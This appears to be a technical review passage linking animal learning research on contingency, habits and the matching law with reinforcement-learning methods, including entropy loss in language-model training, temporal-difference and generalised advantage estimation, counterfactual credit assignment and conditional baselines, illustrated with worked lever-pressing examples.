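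Switching between levers is not enough by itself to keep a rat sensitive to devaluation, however. In a 2004 experiment by Holland, rats with two responses remained sensitive if the responses earned different foods, but not if both earned the same food. Perez and Dickinson propose that a rat with one food gets about as much of it while working on the other lever, so the correlation for each lever is close to zero. ΔP is also close to zero if the rat spends most of its remaining time on an alternative that yields food equally often, because P(O|¬A) is then almost as high as P(O|A).

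Bouton notes that surprisingly few experiments have directly tested whether a falling correlation creates habits with practice, and some of the experiments in that review are evidence against it. Rats that pressed during a tone stayed goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas about 360 can be enough to produce a habit when the lever is always available. The theory can explain this by the correlation between pressing and food across the session. In that experiment, only about half the tones brought any food. When every tone brought at least one pellet, a habit did form, although the rats still pressed and ate mainly during the tone. The correlation across the session should have been at least as high as before, so the theory predicts that these rats would also stay goal-directed.

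Bouton proposes that animals pay less attention to an action once its reward is predictable, and that an action performed without attention becomes a habit. When half the tones bring no food, the reward stays uncertain at every tone, so attention stays high. An exception to this explanation is that when the cue was the insertion of the lever into the box, rats formed a habit whether or not every insertion led to food.

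Bouton also reviews evidence that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can reverse a habit, restoring sensitivity to devaluation. Perez and Dickinson's model could explain a recovery if the animal began to vary its pressing and so experienced a higher correlation, but a change of surroundings would not by itself raise the correlation in memory. The experiments give good reason to think that varied experience protects goal-directed action, but they don't show that the animal is computing a correlation.

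### Entropy loss in language models

The behaviour of language models also narrows during training by reward. Researchers usually measure this with entropy, the average of −log π over the policy's own choices. For the program at the lever, entropy is 0.69 when π is 0.5, 0.33 when π is 0.9 and 0.06 when π is 0.99. For language models, researchers calculate entropy at each token and average the results.

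Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families on mathematics and programming for 2,400 updates. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 updates. Within each run, a simple curve described the relation between the two:

R = −a exp(H) + b

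where R is the test score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. Since H cannot fall below zero, the curve implies a highest possible score of b − a. Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for performance.

The lever example shows why such a curve need not mean that lost entropy causes the improvement or sets its limit. Suppose food comes with probability 0.6 after a press and 0.2 otherwise. If the program presses with probability π, its expected reward is 0.2 + 0.4π. As π rises from 0.5 to 1, reward rises and entropy falls because both depend on π. At π = 1, reward is at its maximum and entropy is zero. Low entropy does harm only if the contingency later changes or if there is a better action that the policy rarely or never tries.

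Cui and colleagues also derived how one update changes entropy. If the policy has a separate preference for each action, then for an ordinary policy gradient

change in H ≈ −α × Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a))

and for a natural gradient

change in H ≈ −α × Cov(log π(a), A(a))

where α is the step size and the covariance is over the policy's choices. Entropy falls when the likelier actions are also the better ones, and rises when a rare action is better. For the lever, the natural-gradient formula becomes

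change in H ≈ −α × π(1 − π) × ΔP × log(π / (1 − π))

At π = 0.9, this is −0.079α when ΔP is 0.4 and +0.079α when ΔP is −0.4. So after a reversal, a saturated policy should choose more randomly before it consistently chooses the other action.

When Cui and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model without clipping, the measured covariance closely followed the fall in entropy and stayed positive throughout. It was larger for easy problems, where the answers the model favoured were more often right. The formula is a first-order approximation that leaves out clipping. Chen and colleagues point out that it predicts no change in entropy when rewards are random, but they observed a change.

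### Remedies and their effects

The traditional remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. In Cui and colleagues' tests, small bonuses had little effect and the largest made entropy explode. One bonus size in between kept entropy stable, but the model did no better than with other sizes. A penalty for moving away from the original model also stabilised entropy, but it lowered test scores.

They had more success by acting on very few tokens. At the first update, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their method Clip-Cov excludes a random selection of high-covariance tokens, about 0.02% of the total, from each update. KL-Cov instead penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. The table gives average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems.

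| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The gain was larger for the bigger model, which may have had more good alternatives to lose. But Cui and colleagues found no relation, among the settings they tried, between how much entropy a remedy preserved and how well the model performed.

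Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared more remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They sampled 64 answers to each problem and recorded the share of answers that were right and the share of problems with at least one right answer. The scores below are averages over five sets of mathematics problems. Unless marked otherwise in the table, they made four updates from each batch of answers.

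| Method | Entropy | Answers right (%) | Problems solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Entropy bonus that adjusts itself | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Adjustable weight on positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

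The remedies raised entropy at least tenfold but hardly changed the share of right answers. With the self-adjusting bonus, the model kept improving while its entropy stayed near its starting level, so improvement doesn't require a loss of entropy. The benefit is clearer in the last column, where every remedy beat GRPO with four updates. This matters because a problem that the model never solves produces no updates. Making one update per batch gave much of this benefit, though average accuracy was slightly lower.

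Jin and colleagues traced the loss of entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. A policy samples its likely tokens most often, so rewarding what it samples tends to make those tokens even more likely. Entropy fell to 0.015 when they trained only on tokens whose advantage was zero or above, and rose to 0.88 when they trained only on those at zero or below. Both runs ended with fewer right answers than GRPO. Chung and colleagues found the same pattern with low and high baselines. A low baseline makes the signal mostly positive, so a program commits early, while a high one makes it mostly negative, so the program keeps trying other actions. The remedy in the last row of the table uses both positive and negative advantages but gives the positive ones less weight when entropy is low.

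More entropy is not always better. On programming problems held out of training, scores tended to be higher when entropy was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.89 over the course of training. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adjusting the clipping limits can prevent the collapse in entropy. The problem persists in practice, however. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with this kind of training, describes turning to Clip-Cov after remedies aimed at the average entropy had failed.

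## Rewards that depend on earlier actions

When a choice changes the rewards available later, a program that keeps trying all its options can measure the contingency of each choice accurately and still earn less than it could. On an interval schedule, for example, a press uses up food that the next press would have collected. ΔP covers only the outcome of the current choice, but the true policy gradient also includes that choice's effect on every later reward. Most learning rules capture only part of that effect.

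### An option that waits to be chosen

Suppose a program chooses between two options on every trial. Option 2 delivers one pellet with probability 0.2. Option 1 delivers one only when it is armed. Just before each trial, an unarmed option 1 becomes armed with probability 0.1, and it stays armed until the program chooses it. The program gets no signal showing whether option 1 is armed, and chooses it with the same probability p on every trial.

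Let x be the probability that option 1 is armed when the program makes a choice. Either it was armed on the last trial and the program left it alone, or it has just become armed:

x = x(1 − p) + 0.1 × (1 − x(1 − p))

Solving for x gives

x = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9p)

The more often the program chooses option 1, the less each choice of it pays.

| p | Payoff of option 1 per choice | Payoff minus that of option 2 | Reward per trial | Effect on reward per trial of raising p by 0.01 |
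|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.224 | +0.0028 |
| 0.137 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.234 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.221 | −0.0013 |
| 0.444 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.200 | −0.0016 |
| 0.70 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.156 | −0.0018 |

The third column is ΔP for option 1. A program that learns only from the reward on the current trial raises p while ΔP is positive and lowers it while ΔP is negative, so it settles at p = 0.444. It then gets 0.200 pellets per trial, the same as if it never chose option 1. The best constant p is 0.137, which yields 17% more. At p = 0.137, option 1 yields more than twice as many pellets per choice as option 2, but choosing it more often would reduce the total.

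The missing effect is on later trials. At p = 0.444, the program's average reward on the current trial is the same whether it chooses option 1 or option 2. But choosing option 1 has a 0.2 probability of emptying an armed option that would otherwise have stayed armed for the next trial. An emptied option re-arms at once with probability 0.1, and the program would have collected the waiting pellet on the next trial with probability 0.444, so the average loss on the next trial is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.444 = 0.08. The loss halves on each trial after that, to 0.04, 0.02 and so on, and adds up to 0.16. This total is the slope of reward against p at that point, and the current-choice rule omits all of it.

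### Matching and maximising

The program that settles at p = 0.444 follows the matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein described in 1961. An animal follows this law if it divides its choices among the options in the same proportions as the rewards it gets from them. At p = 0.444, the program gets 0.089 pellets per trial from option 1 and 0.111 from option 2, so option 1 supplies 44% of its pellets and receives 44% of its choices. Equivalently, the total reward from an option divided by the number of times the animal chooses it is the same for every option it still chooses.

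Animals of many species come close to matching, and Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, proved that a broad class of learning rules leads to it. In these rules, a synapse changes on average in proportion to the covariance between the reward R and some measure of neural activity N. Learning stops when that covariance is zero. If the reward depends on the neurons only through the choice they produce, then

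Cov(R, N) = p(1 − p) × (E[R|1] − E[R|2]) × (E[N|1] − E[N|2])

where E[R|1] is the average reward on trials when the animal chose option 1, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If the animal still chooses both options, and the neurons are more active for one choice than for the other, the covariance can be zero only when the two payoffs are equal. That is the matching law, and the result does not depend on how the network is wired. The proof does treat the synapses as having settled at fixed strengths, and large continuing fluctuations can shift the resting point.

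*Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, a study of fruit flies, gives an intuitive version of the argument. According to the study, only an animal that matches receives reward from both options at the rate it expects, so its synapses stop changing only when it matches.

Psychologists already had a theory of how animals reach matching. According to melioration theory, an animal shifts its choices towards whichever option currently pays more. In *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* (2010), Loewenstein wrote this as a rule for the probability of choosing each option:

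rate of change of p_i = η × p_i × (E[R|i] − E[R])

where η is a learning rate. The expression in brackets is the advantage of option i, calculated from the current reward alone. Loewenstein showed that covariance rules produce this behaviour on average in any two-option network, with the network's details affecting only the learning rate. If the payoffs are fixed, as they were at the lever, they can never become equal, so the animal ends up always choosing the better option. Matching and maximising are then the same.

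Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, showed exactly what a matching learner leaves out. Let r₁ and r₂ be the payoffs per choice. The average reward is p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂, and its derivative is

(r₁ − r₂) + p × dr₁/dp + (1 − p) × dr₂/dp

The first term is the immediate contrast between the options. The other two describe how the payoffs change with the learner's behaviour. Any method for maximising reward that omits those two terms will stop at matching. For the armed option at p = 0.444, the first and third terms are zero and the second is −0.16.

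The loss can be larger than in this example. Sakai and Fukai constructed a task in which option 1 is never rewarded if the last choice was also option 1, and always rewarded if the last choice was option 2. Option 2 is rewarded with probability 0.2 after option 1 and 0.4 after option 2. A matching learner chooses option 1 three times in four and earns an average reward of 0.25 per trial. The best constant policy chooses it one time in four and earns 0.45. Alternating between the options earns 0.6, more than any policy that ignores its last choice can earn.

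Matching often loses no reward, however. It is the best constant policy when both options have to be armed, as on the paired interval schedules that psychologists usually use. An armed option's income rises with p at a rate equal to the square of its payoff, so when the payoffs are equal, as they are under matching, shifting choices from one option to the other gains nothing. *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* likewise describes matching as the best that random choice can do on these schedules, although a fixed sequence of choices would do better. In the earlier example, only option 1 needed arming. Option 2's income rises at a constant 0.2 per choice, so the best policy makes the square of option 1's payoff equal 0.2, which puts the payoff at 0.447.

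For the same reason, many demonstrations of matching cannot show which rule an animal uses. Neiman and Loewenstein (2013), in *Covariance-Based Synaptic Plasticity in an Attractor Network Model Accounts for Fast Adaptation*, analysed six rats that pressed two levers for rewarding brain stimulation. Each lever armed itself after a random wait, averaging between 7.1 and 62.5 seconds, and stayed armed until the rat pressed it. Once per two-hour session, the waits changed without warning. The rats adjusted so quickly that other researchers had doubted they learned in small steps. But a simulated network with a covariance rule adjusted as fast, because small changes in its connections had an exponential effect on how long it stayed at each lever. A covariance rule could therefore explain the rats' behaviour, but because each lever had to arm before a press earned a reward, a rule that maximised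 reward at a constant policy would have led to much the same choices.

### Widening the window

Loewenstein and Seung also proved that adding the covariances of reward with all past neural activity leads to maximising. Seung had explained the connection with REINFORCE two years earlier. Seung (2004), in *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum of policy search*, considered a program that multiplies each reward by a fading memory of its recent scores, called an eligibility trace:

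trace now = (score now) + γ × (trace on the previous trial)

The program gives a choice made k trials ago γ^k times as much credit for a reward as the current choice, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, it learns only from its current choice and settles at matching. As γ approaches 1, it credits each reward to every choice that might have affected it, and its behaviour approaches maximising.

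For the armed option, the resting point for each γ follows from the losses on later trials:

| γ | p at which learning stops | Reward per trial | Variance of the trace, relative to γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 | 0.200 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.327 | 0.218 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.193 | 0.232 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.144 | 0.234 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.234 | No limit |

A short memory provides most of the benefit. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than 1% to the program's income and makes the trace almost ten times as variable, because each reward also strengthens or weakens many unrelated choices. The program could instead count the current and previous choices equally and ignore earlier ones. Seung left open how such intermediate windows depart from matching in general, but in this task the program would settle at p = 0.296 and earn 0.222, which is nearly two-thirds of the way from the matching income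 to the maximum.

Seung therefore regards matching as an approximation to maximising that learns faster and copes better when conditions change. Animals may use more than one time window. In *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*, Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues (2019) analysed primates foraging while payoffs kept changing. The animals departed from matching, and Iigaya and colleagues interpret this as the result of learning over several timescales at once, which is useful when payoffs are unstable.

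### Returns, temporal-difference errors and generalised advantage estimation

Reinforcement learning programs usually add up all the rewards from each action onwards, instead of working back from each reward to the actions before it. This sum is called the return. On average, the return minus V is the action's advantage, so the earlier identity between advantage and contingency still holds if the return replaces the single outcome.

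A return also includes the effects of everything else that happens later, so programs often replace it with a less noisy estimate. In the four common estimates below, r_t is the reward and s_t is the situation at step t.

| Estimate of the advantage | Formula | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Full return | r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + … − V(s_t) | Noise from all later actions and events |
| Discounted return | r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … − V(s_t) | Distant effects count for too little |
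| Temporal-difference error, δ_t | r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) | Any mistakes in V |
| Generalised advantage estimation | δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + … | A mixture, set by λ |

The temporal-difference error replaces all later rewards with a prediction of them, V(s_{t+1}). If an action leads to a situation that usually ends well, V rises at once and the program can credit the action before any reward arrives. An actor-critic program trains its policy (the actor) this way while another part (the critic) learns V.

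Generalised advantage estimation adds up temporal-difference errors from time t onward, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step. When λ is 0, the estimate is δ_t. When λ is 1, the intermediate value predictions cancel, leaving the discounted return minus V(s_t). With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the error 50 steps after an action has a weight of about 5%. If the critic has learned to predict a reward at that distance, the small weight hardly matters, because V will have changed much earlier. If it has not, the reward barely affects the action's advantage estimate.

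In the armed-option example, suppose the critic has no information about past choices and so gives every trial the same V. Then γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) is the same whichever option the program chose, and the temporal-difference error can favour one option only through the current reward. A program that learns from this error alone therefore settles at matching, even with γ close to 1. With λ = 0.9 and γ close to 1, it would settle at about p = 0.19, as in the γ = 0.9 row of the earlier table, because λ alone sets the length of the window when V carries no information about later rewards.

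In *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008), Sakai and Fukai found this result for actor-critic learning in variations of the interval schedule. The program settled at matching even where another policy would have earned more, though in many practical situations the difference was small. In their other 2008 paper, they showed that the same kind of program maximises reward when its description of the situation includes the relevant past choices. The task then fixes the reward for each choice in each situation, and V accounts for how the choice affects the next situation. They tested this on a task where each reward depended on the current choice and the two before it. A program that considered both earlier choices reached the maximum of 0.9 rewards per trial, which comes from choosing each option twice in a row. Programs that considered only one earlier choice, or none,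 earned less.

For the armed option, the program needs to know how many trials have passed since it last chose that option. After k trials the option is armed with probability 1 − 0.9^k, which is 10% after one trial, 19% after two and 27% after three. The best policy is to choose it every eighth trial, which earns 0.246 pellets per trial, more than any constant p. A program with the same information that considered only the current reward would choose option 1 every third trial, as soon as its payoff exceeded 0.2, and earn 0.224. On that third trial, ΔP is +0.07 for the immediate reward, but choosing option 1 then instead of waiting until the eighth trial loses about 0.07 pellets in the long run, so the contingency of the total reward is negative.

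### Delayed food

An action can also affect later rewards because its own reward comes late. *Free-operant Acquisition with Delayed Reinforcement* (Dickinson, Watt and Griffiths, 1992) reports the experiment mentioned in the discussion of free food. Rats learned to press a lever when food came up to 32 seconds later, but with a 64-second delay they learned only if they had first spent time in the box without the lever. The contingency between pressing and food was the same at every delay.

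Discounting predicts roughly this pattern. Doubling a delay squares the weight a learner gives to the discounted reward, so if food after 32 seconds counted for 20% of its value, food after 64 seconds would count for 4%. Weaker competition from the box as a predictor of food can explain why time in the box helped, but discounting cannot, since the delay was no shorter for those rats.

Delay also affects whether pressing is goal-directed. Urcelay and Jonkman (2019), in *Delayed rewards facilitate habit formation*, trained rats for six days on a schedule that rewarded every press. Each rat learned in two different boxes, one where the food came immediately and one where a different food came after 20 seconds. After eating their fill of one food, the rats pressed less for it if it had been immediate in training, but not if it had been delayed. In a second experiment, rats that spent time in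 the box before each session, without lever or food, did press less for the delayed food after eating their fill of it.

Urcelay and Jonkman's result suggests that the delay weakened what the rats learned about the connection between pressing and food. If the delay had only made the food less valuable, the rats could still have known which food the lever produced, and they should have pressed less once they no longer wanted that food.

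Perez and Dickinson's model offers one explanation. If each sample in memory covers 20 seconds, a 20-second delay puts all the food in the sample after the press that earned it. If the rat's rate of pressing in one sample is independent of its rate in the next, the correlation between presses and food falls to zero. Time in the box without the lever adds samples without presses or food. As Perez and Urcelay point out, these raise the correlation when combined with later samples that contain both.

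This explanation also fits the finding that free food during the time without the lever reduces the benefit, because it adds samples with food and no presses. It fits less well with Dickinson and colleagues' finding that free food did less harm when it was signalled, because a signal would not change the counts in memory. Competition from the box explains that finding better. In their last experiment, each rat pressed different levers in two boxes, and only one of the boxes was also associated with free food. The results again supported an explanation based on what the rat had learned about the box.

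Perez and Urcelay tested people's knowledge of the connection directly. At the end of two of their experiments, participants reported which key had produced shares in which company. On average, they got 1.24 out of 2 correct when feedback had been immediate and 0.96 when it had come five seconds late (p = 0.002). If the delay had only reduced the value of the shares, participants should have known the connection equally well in both conditions. But participants who knew more did not press faster or adjust more when the companies' fortunes changed, so poorer knowledge may not be why the delay affected their pressing. Perez and Urcelay also acknowledge that people may have confused the two keys, because they could press one while waiting for the result of the other.

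In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) found that people gave too little weight to reward information that arrived later, even though learning it sooner had no benefit. The tendency grew with experience and also appeared when participants learned by watching someone else choose. Ordinary impatience cannot explain this, because waiting for the information did not make the rewards less valuable.

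### Counterfactual credit

Discounting gives credit according to contiguity. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, showed this by rearranging the sum in REINFORCE to start from each reward. Every earlier action gets credit for the reward, reduced by a factor of γ for each step between them. At γ = 0.99, an action 100 steps before a reward gets 37% of the full credit, and an action 1,000 steps before gets about 0.004%, even if the reward depended entirely on that action.

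Their alternative, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), replaces the time-based share with a measure of contingency. For an action a in situation s and a later rewarding outcome u, the contribution coefficient is

w = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1

where P(u | s) is the probability of the outcome under the current policy. If the outcome can happen more than once, the formula compares the expected number of occurrences. A positive coefficient means that the action makes the outcome more likely than usual, and a coefficient of zero means that it makes no difference.

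In the lever task, this coefficient is the advantage divided by V. If food follows 60% of presses and 20% of other bins, and the program presses half the time, the coefficient for pressing is 0.6/0.4 − 1 = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the program can also calculate it backwards from the food. Three-quarters of the pellets follow a press, and 0.75/0.5 − 1 is also 0.5. This is the retrospective comparison that Jeong and colleagues proposed for dopamine, expressed as a ratio. The forward and backward calculations give the same answer for a single reward that directly follows the choice.

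The benefit comes when many other rewards fall between an action and the reward it affects. Suppose an agent picks up a key half the time, and the key later opens a door worth 1. On the way, the agent passes 20 places that each hold a coin worth 1 with probability 0.5, whether or not it has the key. The average update to the log-odds of taking the key should be 0.25. REINFORCE with V as the baseline has this average, but the coins make its standard deviation about 1.12. With the correct coefficients, which are zero for the coins, the coins don't affect COCOA's update, and its standard deviation is 0.25. REINFORCE would need about 20 times as many attempts to be equally precise.

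Meulemans and colleagues tested a similar task in which an agent had to pick up a key to get a reward behind a door. COCOA kept performing well as the distance between key and door increased, while the methods they compared it with did worse. They also calculated the true policy gradient and found that COCOA's estimates of it had a higher signal-to-noise ratio.

They proved that the method gives the right update on average if the coefficients are correct and the description of the outcome contains everything needed to predict the reward. The choice of outcome affects which actions get credit. An earlier method, Hindsight Credit Assignment, measured how much an action contributed to reaching a particular later situation. If every sequence of actions leads to a slightly different situation, each action in the sequence was necessary for reaching that exact one, so all of them get full credit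 and the method becomes REINFORCE again. COCOA instead measures how much an action contributed to getting the reward or reaching the object that provides it, which the agent might have done in other ways.

In practice, an agent has to learn the coefficients from its own experience, so the problem of saturated policies returns. An agent that nearly always takes the key has little evidence about how often the door would open without it.

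Distant effects are also a problem for language models that act as agents, making dozens of searches, edits or other decisions before a single reward. Standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it neither discounts earlier steps nor distinguishes useful steps from irrelevant ones. Suppose an agent makes 50 independent two-way decisions, each with equal probabilities, and only one of them determines success. After 100 attempts, the pushes on the decisive choice add up to 50, while those on each irrelevant choice typically add up to about 5, in a random direction. The agent has therefore also changed its behaviour in 49 ways that make no difference to the reward. Sampling several continuations from the same intermediate step would give that step its own estimate of contingency, but would require generating many more attempts.

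## What the baseline is conditioned on

A lever press can seem to help or not depending on which bins are counted. A learner that presses most when food is plentiful will find more food after its presses than at other times, even if pressing does nothing. A policy-gradient program usually avoids crediting the press for this extra food, because its score compares each action with how often the program takes that action in the same situation. It can still err if it cannot observe the situation, if it has the wrong probabilities for its own actions, or if something else chose the actions.

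### Pooled and conditional contingency

Suppose a light above the lever is on in half the bins. Food arrives in 80% of bins with the light on and 20% with it off, whether or not the program presses. The program presses with probability 0.8 when the light is on and 0.2 when it is off. Over 200 bins, the average counts are:

| | Food after a press | Food without a press | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 64 of 80 bins | 16 of 20 bins | 0 |
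| Light off | 4 of 20 bins | 16 of 80 bins | 0 |
| All bins | 68 of 100 bins | 32 of 100 bins | 0.36 |

The pooled ΔP, computed over all the bins, is 0.36, but the conditional ΔP, computed over bins with the same light state, is zero. The pooled ΔP is positive only because most presses happen when the light is on.

Pooling can even reverse the sign, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If each press lowered the chance of food by 0.1, from 0.85 to 0.75 with the light on and from 0.25 to 0.15 with it off, the pooled probabilities would be 0.63 after a press and 0.37 without one. Pressing would appear to raise the chance of food even though it lowered that chance in both conditions.

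### Do people use conditional contingency?

Cheng and Novick (1992), in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, argued that people compute ΔP over a "focal set", the events they take to be relevant. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. One can test this by comparing barometer readings separately among occasions when atmospheric pressure dropped and occasions when it did not. If the reading makes no difference to the chance of a storm in either set, it is a spurious cause.

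The focal set also explains why people say that lightning, not oxygen, caused a forest fire. Oxygen is present in every forest they are comparing, so its ΔP in that set is undefined, just as the ΔP of pressing is undefined for a program that always presses. Cheng and Novick class oxygen as an enabling condition because it makes a difference in other sets of events.

Spellman (1996), in *Acting as Intuitive Scientists*, showed people the effects of two possible causes that sometimes varied together, and their ratings followed conditional rather than pooled contingency. Conditional contingency also fits the judgements Chapman and Robbins collected about invented stocks, since a new stock adds nothing when it is paired with one that already predicts a rise in the market.

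The Rescorla-Wagner rule behaves the same way if the light is one of its cues. The weights settle at 0.2 for the box, 0.6 for the light and zero for the press. Without the light as a cue, the weight for the press would settle at 0.36.

However, people do not always compare the right cases. *Contingency inferences from base rates* (Pivecka, Ingendahl and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler strategy of assuming that common events go together. Suppose nine patients receive treatment X and six recover, while three others receive treatment Y and all recover. The recovery rate is higher with Y, but people tend to link X with recovery because both are common.

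In their first experiment, participants learned about four contexts and drew conclusions that matched how common the events were but contradicted the true contingency within each context. Someone using this strategy at the lever would think that pressing works whether the light is on or off, because presses and food are both common when it is on and both rare when it is off. Looking at each context separately would not correct the error.

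### What the score already controls for

Now let the program keep one adjustable log-odds of pressing for each state of the light. Its score in a bin is y − p_c, where p_c is its probability of pressing under the current light. With any fixed baseline b, the average update under that light is

E[(r − b)(y − p_c)] = p_c(1 − p_c)ΔP_c

where ΔP_c is the conditional contingency. The baseline drops out because the score averages zero under each light separately. The program can therefore use a single baseline of 0.5, the overall mean reward, and still have an average update of zero under both lights.

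A cruder rule needs more help from the baseline. The table gives the average update over all bins when pressing has no effect.

| Multiplier | Baseline of 0.5 in every bin | Baseline of 0.8 with the light on, 0.2 with it off |
|---|---|---|
| y | 0.09 | 0 |
| y − 0.5, using the overall rate of pressing | 0.09 | 0 |
| y − p_c, the exact score | 0 | 0 |

The average update is correct if either the score or the baseline accounts for the light. With the exact score, a baseline that ignores the light adds noise but doesn't change the average. The average squared update is 0.04 with this single baseline and 0.026 with a separate baseline for each state of the light.

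*Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues, 2017) uses the same property in a program that decides when to suggest that people go for a walk. How much someone walks without a suggestion depends on weather, work and other things that are hard to model. The program multiplies the observed reward by the action minus its probability, so on average only the effect of the suggestion remains. It also keeps the probability of sending a suggestion between fixed limits, so it never stops comparing sending and not sending. But the noise in a single estimate still grows with the reward that would have come without a suggestion.

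The baseline can also use information that the policy does not have. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which Alice plays football badly, but her team wins because a new teammate, Megan, is very good. An ordinary baseline is based on an average teammate, so the win strengthens everything Alice did. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill is higher, so Alice's actions get little credit for the win. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) proves that such baselines leave the average update unchanged when the extra information is about outside events that the action does not affect.

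A baseline that uses information about the action's consequences can cancel the action's effect. If the baseline at the lever depended on whether the food dispenser had just clicked, it would predict every pellet, and the program would learn nothing even if pressing the lever produced food. Mesnard and colleagues therefore require the extra information to be independent of the action, given the policy's input. If it isn't, they multiply the baseline by the policy's probability for the action, divided by the action's probability once the extra information is known.

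*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that a value function that averages over hidden conditions gives biased estimates of the advantage. This is true within any one condition. With the light on, for example, a baseline of 0.5 overestimates the advantage of both actions by 0.3. But because the error is the same for both actions, it cancels from the average update as long as the program uses the correct probabilities for its own choices.

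### The advantage as a causal effect

The causal reading of the advantage in *Direct Advantage Estimation* requires that the learner sees the full situation and that no hidden factor influences both the action and the return.

The paper illustrates how the advantage differs from an ordinary action value with a chain of identical choices, where going up always gives a reward of 1 and going down gives 0. Neither choice affects what comes next. The value of going up still includes all later rewards, so it changes whenever the policy changes at a later step. The advantage depends only on the policy at the current step, because the later rewards cancel. In the video game Breakout, the advantages also changed less than the action values between policy updates. The advantage loses this stability if each action leads to a completely different future.

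*Learning Endogenous Representation in Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Estimation* calls the earlier causal link "largely analogical" and tries to make it more precise. It separates the variables that the agent affects from those it does not, and shows that the advantage can be written using only the variables the agent affects, while action values generally require both. In the lever example, the light raises the value of both pressing and not pressing from 0.2 to 0.8, but both advantages stay at zero.

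An advantage is an average effect, so it doesn't show whether a particular pellet would have come without the action. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) split the return into the average expected at the start, the effects of the agent's actions and the effects of chance. Suppose food follows 60% of presses and 20% of bins without a press, and the program presses in half of the bins. A pellet after a press is worth 1, of which 0.4 is the average reward, 0.2 is the advantage of pressing and 0.4 is luck.

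### Hidden contexts, wrong probabilities and borrowed data

A program that cannot see the light breaks the assumption of full observation, but this does not create a false contingency. The program has to press equally often whether the light is on or off, so its presses cannot be more common when food is plentiful. However, it can learn only the average effect of pressing. If pressing raised the chance of food by 0.4 with the light on and lowered it by 0.2 with the light off, the average effect would be +0.1. The program would learn to press all the time, and would gain only half as much as it would by pressing only when the light is on. No baseline can fix this, because the policy cannot respond to whether the light is on.

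Memory can sometimes help the program infer whether the light is on. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) replaces the situation with the history of observations, actions and rewards. If the light stayed on for many bins at a time, recent food would be a good clue to its state. If the program used this history, its score would have to use the probability of pressing given the same history.

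The score must also average zero in each context, and it doesn't when the recorded probabilities are wrong. Suppose the program presses with probability 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the light, but the recorded probability is 0.5 in every bin. With a single baseline, the average update is +0.09 per bin even though pressing does nothing. A separate baseline for each light would correct this. In causal inference, the probability of receiving a treatment is called the propensity score, and *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) points out that a policy's probability of choosing an action is a propensity score.

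Data from another policy break the condition that the learner's own policy chose the actions. Suppose a program that presses half the time learns from the records of an operator who pressed in 80% of bins with the light on and 20% with it off. If it computes scores from its own probability of 0.5, it makes the same error of +0.09. Dividing each count by the operator's probability for that choice removes the error:

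- After a press, the weighted number of bins with food is 64/0.8 + 4/0.2 = 100, out of 80/0.8 + 20/0.2 = 200.
- Without a press, it is 16/0.2 + 16/0.8 = 100, also out of 200.

Both probabilities are now 0.5, so ΔP is zero. The calculation requires only the operator's probability for each choice, not the state of the light. It fails if the operator never made one of the choices in one of the light's states. It also fails if the light influenced the operator and the records contain neither the light's state nor the correct probabilities.

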